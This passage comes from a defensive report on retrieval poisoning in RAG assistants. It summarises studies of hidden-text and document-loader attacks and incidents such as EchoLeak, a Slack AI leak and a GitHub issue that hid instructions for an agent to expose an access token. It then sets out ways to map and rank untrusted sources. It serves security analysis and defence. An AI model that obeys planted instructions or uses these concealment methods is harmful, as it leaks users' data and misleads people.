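*Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Go and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind. The researchers studied LangChain's loaders, text splitters and prompt templates, then hid a string of about 30 tokens in each of 30 documents, such as installation instructions and medication guides. The visible text stayed correct. They used the target model's internal calculations to choose the string's wording, and placed the string near the key information so that both would fall in the same chunk.

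The attack succeeded 88% of the time on average against three open models. In ChatChat, a real application built with LangChain, the string reached the model for 26 of the 30 documents and changed the answer for 20 of those, so the earlier formula gives a success rate of 26/30 × 20/26 = 0.67.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the strings depended heavily on the prompt. When Zhang, Go and colleagues changed the prompt template, only 57% of the previously successful strings still worked.

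A year later, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular loaders on Word files, web pages and PDFs altered with 19 techniques. Some techniques add text that readers can't see, for example by making it transparent or setting its size to zero. Others disguise visible text so that the loader extracts something else. The study's code, published in Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, disguises text using invisible characters and lookalike letters from other alphabets.

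At the loading stage, the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This rate isn't comparable with the share of questions a system answers wrongly, but Castagnaro and colleagues also reported high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

Loaders haven't closed the gap since. Liu and Ming identified 25 ways in which a PDF's extracted text can differ from the displayed page, then tested common extraction tools:

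| Tool | Differences that reached the extracted text, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| LlamaParse | 10 |

The lower scores don't prove that those tools are safer, because in some tests a tool failed or dropped text instead of extracting the page correctly.

They also sent PDFs to seven commercial AI services in March 2026. Each service gave the attacker's version at least once for 12 to 21 of the 25 differences. Of the 169 combinations of technique, service and task that worked at least once, 161 worked in at least eight of ten attempts. When the researchers removed the manipulation from the files, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's version.

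Li tested ten widely used extractors for Office files and found 31 kinds of content for which at least one extractor's output differed from what the file displays. For 19 of them, the extractor returned text that a reader wouldn't normally see, such as a presentation's speaker notes, and for the other 12 it dropped visible text, such as a footer with a safety limit. Li then built five attacks, none of which contained instructions for the model, and tried them on eight chat assistants and coding agents in October 2026. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials.

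How a product read the file mattered more than which model it used. The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials. They misled Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company, in only 24%, because it usually unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In a separate test, Li gave three current models the same badly extracted text, and all three gave the attacker's answer every time. Tallowby therefore couldn't fix a bad loader by buying a better model.

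Both 2026 studies gave files directly to the AI services, without a vector database. A planted file on Tallowby's shared drive would also have to match somebody's question, but it could then mislead many employees.

### Removing hidden text

A loader can try to discard text that a reader wouldn't see. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested this on a complete RAG system with 6,200 pages that imitated social media. They planted instructions in places such as invisible text, image descriptions and labels for screen readers. The models followed the instructions for 24.9% of questions, despite an instruction in the prompt not to obey anything in the retrieved text.

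Removing hidden page elements lowered the rate to 13.1% but had almost no effect on instructions written with invisible characters, which needed a separate clean-up. Adding that clean-up and requiring every sentence in an answer to cite a retrieved passage lowered the rate to 4.7%. About half of the remaining failures came from instructions in the visible body text, which the cleaning is designed to preserve.

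Rejecting every file that contains hidden text would be impractical, since Li found speaker notes in 71% of ordinary presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. Li's defence, Prism, instead applies a file's display rules to work out what a reader would see. It recovered the displayed text of all 28 additional test documents, and most of the work took about half a millisecond per document. Files with freely positioned text boxes, including nearly all presentations, need a check that takes about 12 seconds.

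Another option is to turn each page into an image and have a model read the image. In OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, a small test with a single PDF, most open-source tools included invisible text in their output but some cloud services didn't, probably because they worked from images. Li estimates that reading images costs roughly 100 times as much as extracting text. Liu and Ming found that one chat service seemed to read short PDFs as images but switched to text extraction for longer ones, which exposed it to invisible text again.

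None of these methods would remove the comment about backups, because it was visible. An image would show the grey box and the heading, but that helps only if the model records them when it turns the image into text. The citation rule wouldn't help much either, since the assistant could repeat the false claim and correctly cite the passage it came from.

### Carrying an author label to the prompt

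To keep authorship, Tallowby's ingestion job would have to do four things:

1. Record who wrote each passage before turning the page into plain text. On the product page, the job can use the container that holds the comments. On a forum, it can use the account details that the platform supplies separately.
2. Split the text wherever the author changes, and only then cut it into chunks, so that no chunk has two authors.
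3. Store the author in a separate field with every chunk.
4. Print that field beside the chunk in the prompt. LangChain users have to write a template for this, while LlamaIndex includes the metadata automatically. An example in the documentation of LlamaIndex even has an author field.

A few author categories, such as "staff", "partner" and "public", would probably be more useful than names, because the company can decide how far to trust each category, whereas a model can't judge how far to trust a username.

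As with the forged GitHub threads, the job can't rely on a label that comes from the passage itself. Labels in the finished prompt are also text, so a comment could imitate the start of a new passage from staff. The template can prevent this by setting off each chunk with start and end markers that the chunk's text can't reproduce.

Files are harder to label than comments because whoever creates a file can usually put any name in its author field. OneOffTech notes that PDFs also carry identifiers, which a company's document system could stamp and later check, though most of the tools it tested ignore them. A contractor who has received one of Tallowby's PDFs could presumably copy its identifier into another file, so Tallowby would also need to compare the contents to confirm that a file is its own.

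Even a correct label has no effect unless some part of the system acts on it. If the prompt marks the backup claim as "public" but gives the model no rule for public text, the model may still repeat the claim. Tallowby could tell the assistant to attribute such claims to a customer, or have the retriever exclude public text when a question is about deleting data. The second rule is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

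The label also can't show whether a claim is true, so a rule excluding all public text would remove the forum's licence-key fix along with the false advice.

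## Why teams leave these sources out of their threat models

A team will label each passage with its author only if it thinks the author matters. There is little direct evidence on whether teams underestimate the danger from outsiders' text, though articles about RAG security often claim that they do. No one appears to have published a survey of people who build RAG systems about whether strangers can write to the sources they ingest. The closest studies covered attacks on trained models, what companies want from RAG, or the worries of people who build agents.

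### Surveys of machine-learning teams

The older studies come from adversarial machine learning, the field that covers deliberate attacks on models that learn from data. In these studies, "poisoning" means tampering with training data.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the people responsible for machine learning and for security at 28 organisations. When asked which attack would hurt their organisation most, they put poisoning first with 10 votes, ahead of model theft with 6. Yet only 6 of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to deal with any kind of attack on machine learning, and all 6 were large organisations or government bodies.

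These results are compatible because the list contained only attacks on machine learning. Poisoning could come first on it and still rank far below ordinary threats. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and began posting abuse within a day. Tay resembles a retrieval store filled from a public forum more than most training-data attacks do, because strangers supplied the text just by writing to it.

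Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They first asked about the most pressing security problems without naming any attack. Participants mentioned poisoning 7 times and ordinary security problems, such as controlling user access, 35 times. About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely, and 17% thought it likely.

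Two participants reported actual poisoning, though one gave no useful detail. The other described a partner company's employees who feared that automation would replace them and sabotaged the labels they were adding to training data. Labeling the data was their job, which is a reason to be careful with Tallowby's partner feed as well as its forum.

Smaller studies found that practitioners' knowledge of attacks on models was patchy. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. The interviewees often confused these attacks with ordinary security problems, for example by moving from manipulated inputs to cryptographic keys in a single sentence. But they also tended to describe a whole workflow instead of just the model, which should make an ingestion job easier to notice. Boenisch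 and colleagues (2021) found low security awareness among machine-learning practitioners, although later papers disagree about whether 83 or 72 people took part. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners and found that many had little exposure to these attacks or to tools for dealing with them.

More knowledge might make teams less likely to overlook these sources, but the evidence is weak. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The p-values were 0.017 for education in security and 0.035 for work in it, against 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. With 12 people, the gap between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. The researchers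 also ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.05/6 = 0.008, which neither security result meets. Their second study tested hacking exercises as a way of teaching the subject to 15 students, so it is weak evidence about working teams.

The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues is better evidence that people who know about these attacks worry about them more, but the worry may not change much. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models, and found that knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed the systems were.

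### People who build RAG systems and agents

Most of these surveys describe a time before RAG was common. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) studied the most relevant group in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*. Between April and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners who had worked directly on RAG systems and asked them to rate 12 requirements from 1 to 10. Data protection (8.9), answer quality (8.7) and security (8.5) had the highest average scores.

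These practitioners did care about security, by which they meant that nobody should be able to "jailbreak" the system (talk the model out of its rules) or get it to disclose data to the wrong people. Brehme and colleagues report no concerns about planted text, even though two participants had systems that read ticket queues. This is only weak evidence that the participants overlooked the risk, because the interviewers covered many subjects and didn't ask about planted text specifically.

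Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China for *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*. Only one brought up prompt injection on their own, comparing it to attacks on traditional databases. Eight recognised that someone might attack with crafted prompts. The researchers excluded people building agents inside companies, and only one participant had a security background, so a company with a security team may well do better.

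*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) covers people who use agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. Even four participants with related security or development experience showed limited awareness of instructions planted in the text these connections deliver.

The evidence fits the claim that many teams picture an attacker who types into the chat box or steals data, but rarely one who fills in a form and waits for the system to ingest it. It doesn't support the broader claim that teams ignore security.

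### The proposed reasons

Several explanations for this gap are in circulation, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Proposed reason | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Teams mistake where text is stored for who wrote it | A survey about training data, interviews with RAG builders, and practitioners' opinion |
| Teams check the user's question but not the retrieved text | Mostly practitioners' opinion, with some support from interviews and an audit of chatbot plugins |
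| The team that adds a connector doesn't own the source | Interviews about other kinds of software |
| Companies judge data work on coverage and freshness | Interviews with RAG builders, which support freshness better than coverage |
| A tiny planted share seems harmless | Researchers' reasoning about training data |
| Poisoning sounds like a training problem | The wording of surveys and classifications |
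| Teams expect the vendor to handle it | Two interview studies, plus vendors' responses to audits and disclosures |

Nobody has tested any of these explanations, for instance by comparing teams that list their ticket queue as a threat with teams that don't.

### "That's all internal data"

Tallowby's engineers call its tickets internal data because outsiders can't read them. That label makes it easy to assume that outsiders didn't write them either.

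In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues described poisoning to the participants and asked those who thought it irrelevant to explain why. The most common explanation, given 14 times in about 50 replies, was that outsiders had no access to the data. Others relied on a defence, such as using "very few publicly available data" for training. Some of these people were surely right, such as one who worked with data from clinical studies that the company ran itself. But "no access" can mean that outsiders can't read the data or that they can't write it, and a company can keep its records secret while collecting them through a form that anyone can fill in.

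The same confusion could affect RAG. Brehme and colleagues report that practitioners considered security less critical for systems that only employees can use. That makes sense for leaks and jailbreaks, but restricting access doesn't protect against planted text. EchoLeak showed that anyone could plant text by emailing an employee, even though only employees could use Copilot.

Schneider (2026), a consultant, makes the strongest version of the claim in *RAG security*, writing that teams spend hours checking users' input and then approve the ingestion pipeline with little scrutiny because "that's all internal data". The claim rests on one person's experience, with no count of teams, and Schneider sells security assessments of such systems, but it matches what the surveys suggest.

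Schneider also describes a flaw in the AI assistant of Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024, researchers reported that a message planted in a public channel could lead the assistant to build a link that leaked data from a user's conversation. A public channel is open to everyone in the company's own workspace, and the attacker needed an account there. This limits who could carry out the attack, but some companies give contractors accounts. Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged the report and found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

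### Guarding the question box

Engineers have learned from decades of attacks on web forms to distrust text that strangers submit. Retrieved chunks come from the company's own database and don't look like outside input, so it is easy to filter the user's question but not the chunks.

Schneider calls this a "trust paradox", since both texts end up in the same prompt. This is again mainly opinion, but the examples in the interviews fit it. The independent developers talked about users who might type something to extract an agent's instructions or stored knowledge. One recalled a viewer of a digital presenter's show who commented that the presenter was a cat and ordered it to meow 100 times, and it started meowing. The developer described this as something a user did, which is true, but the agent was also reading public comments live, without a vector database.

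Products can also lead teams to overlook these sources. Most chatbot plugins in Kaya and colleagues' audit didn't show the retrieved text in their dashboards, which gives site owners no reason to think of checking it.

### Who owns the source, and what counts as success

At Tallowby, the support team runs the ticket system, the marketing team runs the reviews, and an AI team runs the assistant. To add the ticket queue, an AI engineer asks the support team for permission to read it, and they agree after checking that the engineer is allowed to see customers' data. The support team knows that strangers can open tickets but may not know that the assistant will use them as evidence. The engineer knows how the assistant uses tickets but may not realize that strangers can open them, having perhaps never seen the contact form.

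This account is plausible but not based on any study of connectors. The nearest evidence comes from other software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite interviews in which product managers knew about security but assumed that developers or security experts would handle it, and in which machine-learning practitioners left it to "the IT guys". Five of the 13 RAG builders said that managing access to data was a challenge, but they meant controlling which employees could see which documents. A company can fully solve that problem without knowing who wrote the documents.

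The engineer also has a deadline, and a new connector quickly produces visible benefits because the assistant can answer more questions with more recent information. Three of the practitioners Brehme and colleagues interviewed had chosen RAG partly because its knowledge was easy to update and expand, and six wanted to save time. Staying current mattered most where the data changed quickly. Holding new text back for a check would make the assistant less current, and nobody gets credit for keeping a false forum post from reaching a customer.

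The evidence on whether teams favor broad coverage is more mixed. Ask Astro gave public threads the same authority as official documentation, which suggests that its developers cared more about finding an answer than about who had written it. But some of the RAG builders recommended choosing a narrow subject and loading only data selected for it, mainly to improve the answers. Following this advice also leaves a team with fewer sources that strangers can write to.

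Testing may not reveal the problem either. Eight of the 13 practitioners relied on people to judge whether the retrieved documents and the answers were correct and relevant. A tester would have to ask about Tallowby's backups to see the false claim about them. An expert who knows how the backups work would then notice the error, but a tester who only compares the answer with the retrieved chunk would mark it as correct because the two agree.

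Start-ups had similar priorities before RAG was common. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about goals for machine-learning projects, 13 of 14 respondents said performance was one of their company's goals, and 6 said security was.

### Small shares and old definitions

Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the training data. They argue that this limit makes most published poisoning attacks less useful because those attacks need more data, though they acknowledge that some work with little. Their argument is sensible for a model that learns from all its data together, since a small share usually has a small effect on its overall accuracy.

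An engineer who applies the same reasoning to a RAG store will get the wrong answer, because the model reads only the retrieved chunks. One post in Tallowby's store of 50,000 chunks is 0.002% of the text, but if it is one of five retrieved chunks, it is about 20% of what the model reads. Whether engineers reason this way about RAG is unknown, because no one has surveyed them about it.

The word "poisoning" may also mislead people. Kakkad and colleagues describe poisoning as tampering with a model or its training data, and so did the earlier surveys. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, lists RAG poisoning beside training-data poisoning in its table of development threats, and has a separate table for threats to a system in operation. That classification makes sense for a store that someone fills once before launch, but Tallowby's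 ingestion job runs every night, so strangers can keep adding text while the assistant is in use.

A team that doesn't train models could read such a table and skip the row. Tallowby buys its model from another company, so it can easily answer the question "does anyone tamper with our training data?" This explanation is based on how researchers write, without evidence of how engineers read their work.

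### Leaving it to the vendor

The evidence for this reason is better, although it comes from interviews about AI security in general. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 10 of which rented machine learning as a service. One respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Security analysts also tended to assume that popular machine-learning software from large companies had already been tested against attacks.

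Ten of the 28 independent agent developers passed some of the responsibility to platforms, service providers or users. One said that anything running on another company's platform or cloud service was "their problems and responsibilities". Another thought firms such as OpenAI had more responsibility because they were bigger. Yet 21 of the 28 rarely read the formal documents, such as privacy policies, before connecting an outside service, so many of them couldn't have known what the provider had promised.

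Vendors don't accept full responsibility for securing agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body that leading AI companies set up, calls it a shared responsibility of model developers, deployers and users. The Forum expects model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, and it points deployers, such as Tallowby, to measures like limiting what an agent can access and isolating the environment it runs in. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but the facts support them. A model developer can train a model to ignore instructions in a forum post, but it can't know that Tallowby's forum is open to anyone, or whether a post about backups is true.

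Some vendors know about a route and leave it open. ServiceNow regarded its agents' response to a planted ticket as intended behaviour, and the makers of two popular chatbot plugins hadn't acted on Kaya and colleagues' warnings by publication. Lack of awareness can't explain why a vendor leaves a route open after a warning has reached the right people. The plugin makers may have thought the risk small, or had other work to do. The audit also found choices made before the warnings, such as mixing reviews with the shop's own text, but an audit of software can't show whether its developers considered the risk and accepted it or never thought of it.

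The customer, Tallowby, may believe that the vendor has dealt with outside text, while the vendor regards how to handle it as a setting for Tallowby to choose.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Teams may give these sources a low priority because the risk really is low. Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks in the earlier sections. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes the threat to agents as "still mostly theory", meaning that the best-known examples are demonstrations, but adds that it is no longer confined to laboratories. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says attackers aren't planting memories widely yet, so companies have time to prepare. Security companies usually have a reason to exaggerate a threat, which makes these admissions more believable.

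The best measurement comes from GitHub. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments for text that the website hides from readers but AI agents receive. They found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI systems, and only 43 of these were attacks on someone else's agent:

142.7 million / 43 = about 3.3 million items per attack

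Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Most of the others were instructions to agents about writing style or attempts to keep agents away.

The GitHub rate is a poor forecast for Tallowby's forum. It implies one hidden attack about every 330 years if the forum gets 10,000 new posts a year, but attackers choose their targets. More than half of the 43 attacks were aimed at the agents that a project's own maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run tests. In about one in five, the attacker named that agent's real tools or output fields, and so had studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report for one of Google's coding tools and hid instructions in it for the agent that looks for duplicate reports. The agent was to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

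The count also leaves out instructions in plain view. When Nakibly and Babo tried a keyword search on one month of posts, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, so they searched for concealment instead. That method can't detect a false statement about backups either. And agents on GitHub read these items live, without a vector database.

Many existing attacks are also weak. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed instructions from real web pages in 1.6% of trials. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments from the text, no attack succeeded. A company whose loader already discards such comments therefore has some unplanned protection.

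These results concern crude or hidden instructions, so we can't generalize from them to false statements or to instructions that a careful attacker writes for one product.

Research papers also make the attacker's job look easier than it is by assuming direct access to the data. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adopts PoisonedRAG's assumption that the attacker can put texts "directly into the knowledge database". In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that research on attacks against AI was often "too generous with the attacker" in this respect. However, they were writing about training data, and they found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice.

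The assumption exaggerates the danger to a company whose sources are all closed to outsiders. But at Tallowby it could be falsely reassuring, because an engineer who reads "directly into the knowledge database" may think only of colleagues with permission to write there and forget everyone with a forum account.

Test stores are also often unrealistic. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks on five existing datasets and ten expanded versions. Attacks consistently succeeded less often as the stores gained more relevant text, which supports the advice to document a subject well. On the original datasets, simple methods often did about as well as complicated ones, so an attacker may not need much skill where documentation is thin.

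Hu and colleagues warn that a team may test its assistant with an attack that works only in the laboratory, see the attack fail and wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe.

It is also hard to say how long attacks will stay rare. OWASP publishes a yearly report on agent security. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and reports of breaches. This is a real change, but a vulnerability can be catalogued without anyone having exploited it. The article opens with a backdoor in LiteLLM, a software package that many agent systems use. People downloaded the compromised package nearly 47,000 times in three hours, but this was a software supply chain attack, which worked without any chatbot acting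 on planted text.

### When a low priority is reasonable

Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits. A defence is worth having if

cost of the defence < chance of an attack × loss it would cause × share of that loss the defence prevents

Suppose Tallowby could exclude public text from answers about deleting data for $1,000 a year, that a successful attack would cost it $100,000, and that the rule would prevent 80% of the loss. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 1,000 / (100,000 × 0.8) = 1.25% a year. These figures are invented. A real company could estimate its own, but nobody can supply its chance of being attacked. The GitHub count suggests that this chance is very small for a randomly chosen forum. It is presumably higher for a company that someone has a reason to attack, such as one whose assistant can move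 money or recommend products.

Some teams can reasonably put off adding these sources to their threat models. If only a few employees can write to a store, and they write the documents themselves without pasting in text from customers, planted text from outsiders is a minor concern. The same is true of a trial version with a handful of testers and no access to confidential data. Many systems were at about that stage in 2025, when 12 of the 13 practitioners in Brehme and colleagues' study placed theirs below level 7 on a nine-level scale of readiness. A false answer also matters less if it is easy to correct, so a team whose assistant might suggest the wrong menu for changing the font can wait, even if the assistant reads a public forum.

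Giving these sources a low priority is harder to justify when the assistant reads strangers' text and can also send emails, change records or open confidential files, because an attacker then needs to succeed only once. The same is true of Tallowby's backup question, even though it involves no tool, because a customer who deletes the only copy of their accounts can't recover it.

A team with a good reason to delay securing a source should still list the source in its threat model, along with the reason. Nine of the 28 independent developers said they would deal with security and privacy later, when their product grew or faced a concrete threat. If Tallowby writes down that the ticket queue is open to the public and that only five testers use the assistant, someone can reconsider the decision before customers get access. Without that entry, the team has no reminder to review the queue.

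## How to list and rank the sources

Tallowby's engineers could start their list with the connectors in the assistant's settings, but they also need a diagram of how text moves between the company's systems to find out where each text was written. The connectors show only the last system a text passed through before ingestion, and a stranger may have written it somewhere else.

### Drawing the diagram

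The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a node for the vector database and for every system that ingestion reads.
2. For each of those systems, find out what copies text into it. Draw the new systems too, with an arrow for every copying job, and repeat until nothing new turns up. Include people who paste text by hand and models that rewrite it.
3. Mark every node that outsiders can write to directly.
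4. Follow the arrows forward from the marked nodes and mark everything they lead to. Any store marked by the end can hold a stranger's words.

In symbols, let T₀ be the set of nodes that outsiders can write to directly. Each round adds the nodes one arrow further on:

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {v : an arrow runs from some node in Tᵢ to v}

The work stops when a round adds nothing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are systems.

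Suppose Tallowby also has an internal wiki, which only staff can edit. These are the arrows that lead from the contact form:

| From | Copying job | To |
|---|---|---|
| Contact form | Opens a ticket | Ticket system |
| Ticket system | Nightly ingestion | Assistant's store |
| Ticket system | A model summarises the week's common problems every Friday | Internal wiki |
| Internal wiki | Nightly ingestion | Assistant's store |
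| Internal wiki | Nightly ingestion | Sales team's separate store |

Outsiders can get claims into the wiki, even though a list of permissions would class it as internal. If several strangers open tickets saying that the software keeps its own backups, the Friday summary may repeat the claim on a wiki page that appears to come from staff. The claim is then in two stores, one of which has no connection to the ticket system. Even if Tallowby disconnected the ticket queue from its assistant or deleted the tickets, the claim would still reach the assistant through the wiki.

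This route is harder for an attacker than the direct one, because a summary of common problems would probably leave out a single odd ticket. It is also harder to trace. RAND's *Data Provenance* cites the AI start-up Cleanlab, which notes that companies typically start tracking the origin of data at ingestion. By then, the Friday summary has merged the customers' words into one anonymous paragraph.

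Engineers can test the diagram by submitting a harmless, unique phrase through each public entry point and searching every store for it a week later. If the phrase turns up in an unexpected store, the diagram is missing an arrow. The test can miss copies made by monthly jobs or reworded by a model. Engineers should also try the attacker methods that MITRE lists, such as questioning the assistant about its sources.

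The assistant may also need arrows leading out of it if it saves conversations or writes files that ingestion later collects. For an agent that reads records live, the last arrow ends at the agent instead of a store, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

### Six facts about each source

The diagram shows which sources a stranger can reach but not which to secure first. For that, Tallowby needs six facts about each source. All the entries in this table are invented:

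| Source | Who can write | Cost of an identity | Review before indexing | When deleted text leaves the store | Questions a day that would retrieve one planted text | What the assistant does with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer forum | Anyone with an account | Free | None | Next full rebuild | 4 | Advises customers |
| Support tickets | Anyone | Free, no account needed | None | Next full rebuild | 2 | Advises customers and staff |
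| Internal wiki | Staff, and anyone through the ticket summaries | Free | None | Next full rebuild | 3 | Advises customers and staff |
| Email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Free | Spam filter | Next night | 0.1 | Gives staff bank details for payments |
| Shared drive | Staff and contractors | A contract with Tallowby | An employee approves each file | Next night | 2 | Quotes prices |
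| Partner's API feed | The partner and its customers | $30 a month | Check of the fields | Next night | 1 | States tax codes |
| Product reviews | Buyers | $40, the cheapest product | Moderator | Next night | 0.5 | Advises customers |
| Supplier web pages | Suppliers, and users who comment on their pages | Free on some sites | None | Within a week | 1 | Advises customers |

The product manuals aren't in the table because no arrow reaches them from outside.

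The cost of an identity is the price of one more account. It matters because an attacker may need several accounts to plant posts that support each other or to return after a ban. An engineer can measure how long deleted text stays in the store by posting something harmless, deleting it and searching the store each day.

The number of questions comes from the system's retrieval logs. It should count questions on the subject an attacker would choose, because an average over the whole source would mix popular subjects with ones nobody asks about.

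### From facts to a ranking

These facts can feed a rough estimate of the yearly loss from each source:

expected loss = n × q × d × c × h

Here n is the number of planted texts that enter the store in a year, q is the number of questions a day that retrieve one of them, and d is the number of days that text stays in the store. The chance that a retrieved text changes the answer is c, and h is the average harm from a wrong answer. The value of n depends on who can write to the source, how hard it is to get an identity there, and how well anyone reviews the text. The value of h depends on what the assistant does with the answer.

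The table below uses c = 0.5 throughout, as in the earlier backup example. Its other figures are invented too.

| Source | q | d | h | Loss per planted text | n | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer forum | 4 | 90 | $20 | $3,600 | 1 | $3,600 |
| Email | 0.1 | 30 | $1,000 | $1,500 | 1 | $1,500 |
| Support tickets | 2 | 90 | $20 | $1,800 | 0.5 | $900 |
| Internal wiki | 3 | 180 | $20 | $5,400 | 0.1 | $540 |
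| Shared drive | 2 | 180 | $100 | $18,000 | 0.02 | $360 |
| Partner's API feed | 1 | 60 | $100 | $3,000 | 0.05 | $150 |
| Product reviews | 0.5 | 30 | $20 | $150 | 0.5 | $75 |
| Supplier web pages | 1 | 30 | $20 | $300 | 0.05 | $15 |

For the forum, the loss per planted text is 4 × 90 × 0.5 × $20 = $3,600. The 90 is the average number of days that a post stays in the store if its author deletes it just after ingestion, assuming that Tallowby rebuilds the store from scratch every 180 days.

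If deletions instead reached the store the next night, and moderators usually removed a false post within two days, the post would stay in the store for about three days. The forum's expected loss would fall to 4 × 3 × 0.5 × $20 = $120. The forum would drop from first place to sixth, and email would become first.

The least reliable figure is n, because it is a guess about attackers and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Email would overtake the forum if email's n were only 2.4 times as high. The shared drive ranks first by a wide margin on loss per planted text, which doesn't depend on n. Contractors rarely plant anything, but a false price list that an employee has approved could mislead people for months.

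It therefore makes sense to look at both columns. The forum is in the top three of both, so it is a good place to start. Reviews and supplier pages are at the bottom of both and can wait.

An average cost can also hide a rare, expensive mistake. If 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers about backups do no harm and one destroys a customer's accounts at a cost of $20,000, the average is $20 per wrong answer. Tallowby may therefore reasonably rank a source higher because of its worst case.

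### What OWASP, ATLAS and the meta-model ask for

The published frameworks cover parts of this list. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* advises teams to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the store regularly, tag and classify its contents, and keep retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The logs would supply q. The advice about trusted sources is less useful, because Tallowby trusts its own ticket system. The entry's poisoning scenario is closer to the problem. In it, a job applicant hides instructions in a résumé, and a screening system recommends the applicant. Any company that indexes job applications should add its careers page to the diagram.

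The same entry fell from eighth to ninth on the 2026 list, with its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Its rank is a poor reason to postpone the work, because the list covers every kind of language-model application, including those with no vector database, and a planted text can also fall under other headings.

The method behind the list has limits too. Practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight, and the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. These databases mostly count reported flaws, not planted texts that changed an answer. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to good defences, but prompt injections may also rarely get a database entry. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident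 data, so practitioners may worry too little about wrong answers.

Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly. Bargury has a commercial interest in saying so, but the finding supports weighting the last column of Tallowby's table heavily in the ranking.

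ATLAS describes what attackers do rather than what teams should record, but its entries suggest what to look for. For example, MITRE describes attackers placing documents "in a location the RAG indexes", so a team needs a list of those locations. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, connects attacks with defences through "artifacts", such as files or databases. MITRE has yet to define any artifacts for these entries, so the link to defences is incomplete.

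The October 2026 meta-model from Nouyep and colleagues is the most specific of the three. It asks a team to record six properties of its system:

- the type of RAG (text, knowledge graph or multimodal)
- the ingestion source (internal, authenticated or open)
- the network exposure (isolated, internal or public)
- whether the system remembers conversations
- where the language model runs
- whether the system can take actions

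A set of rules then takes a catalogue of 41 risks, removes those that can't apply, and labels some of the others as higher or lower. A text-only assistant with no conversation memory, like Tallowby's, avoids six of the risks and keeps 35. Nouyep and colleagues' example, a multimodal shopping search engine, keeps 40. They argue that telling risks apart is more valuable than removing them, but in that example the rules label only three risks as higher and none as lower.

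The larger problem for ranking sources is that each property has one value for the whole system. Tallowby's ingestion is "open" because of its forum, but if the company dropped the forum and kept the supplier pages, ingestion would still be "open" and the profile of 35 risks wouldn't change. The meta-model also leaves out combinations of attacks. No one has tested it on a production system yet, and a single person extracted the data behind it.

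| Fact to record | OWASP's entry | ATLAS entries on planted text | Meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sources feed the store | Only as "trusted and verified" | As something attackers look for | No |
| Who can write | No | No | One value for the whole system |
| Cost of an identity | No | No | No |
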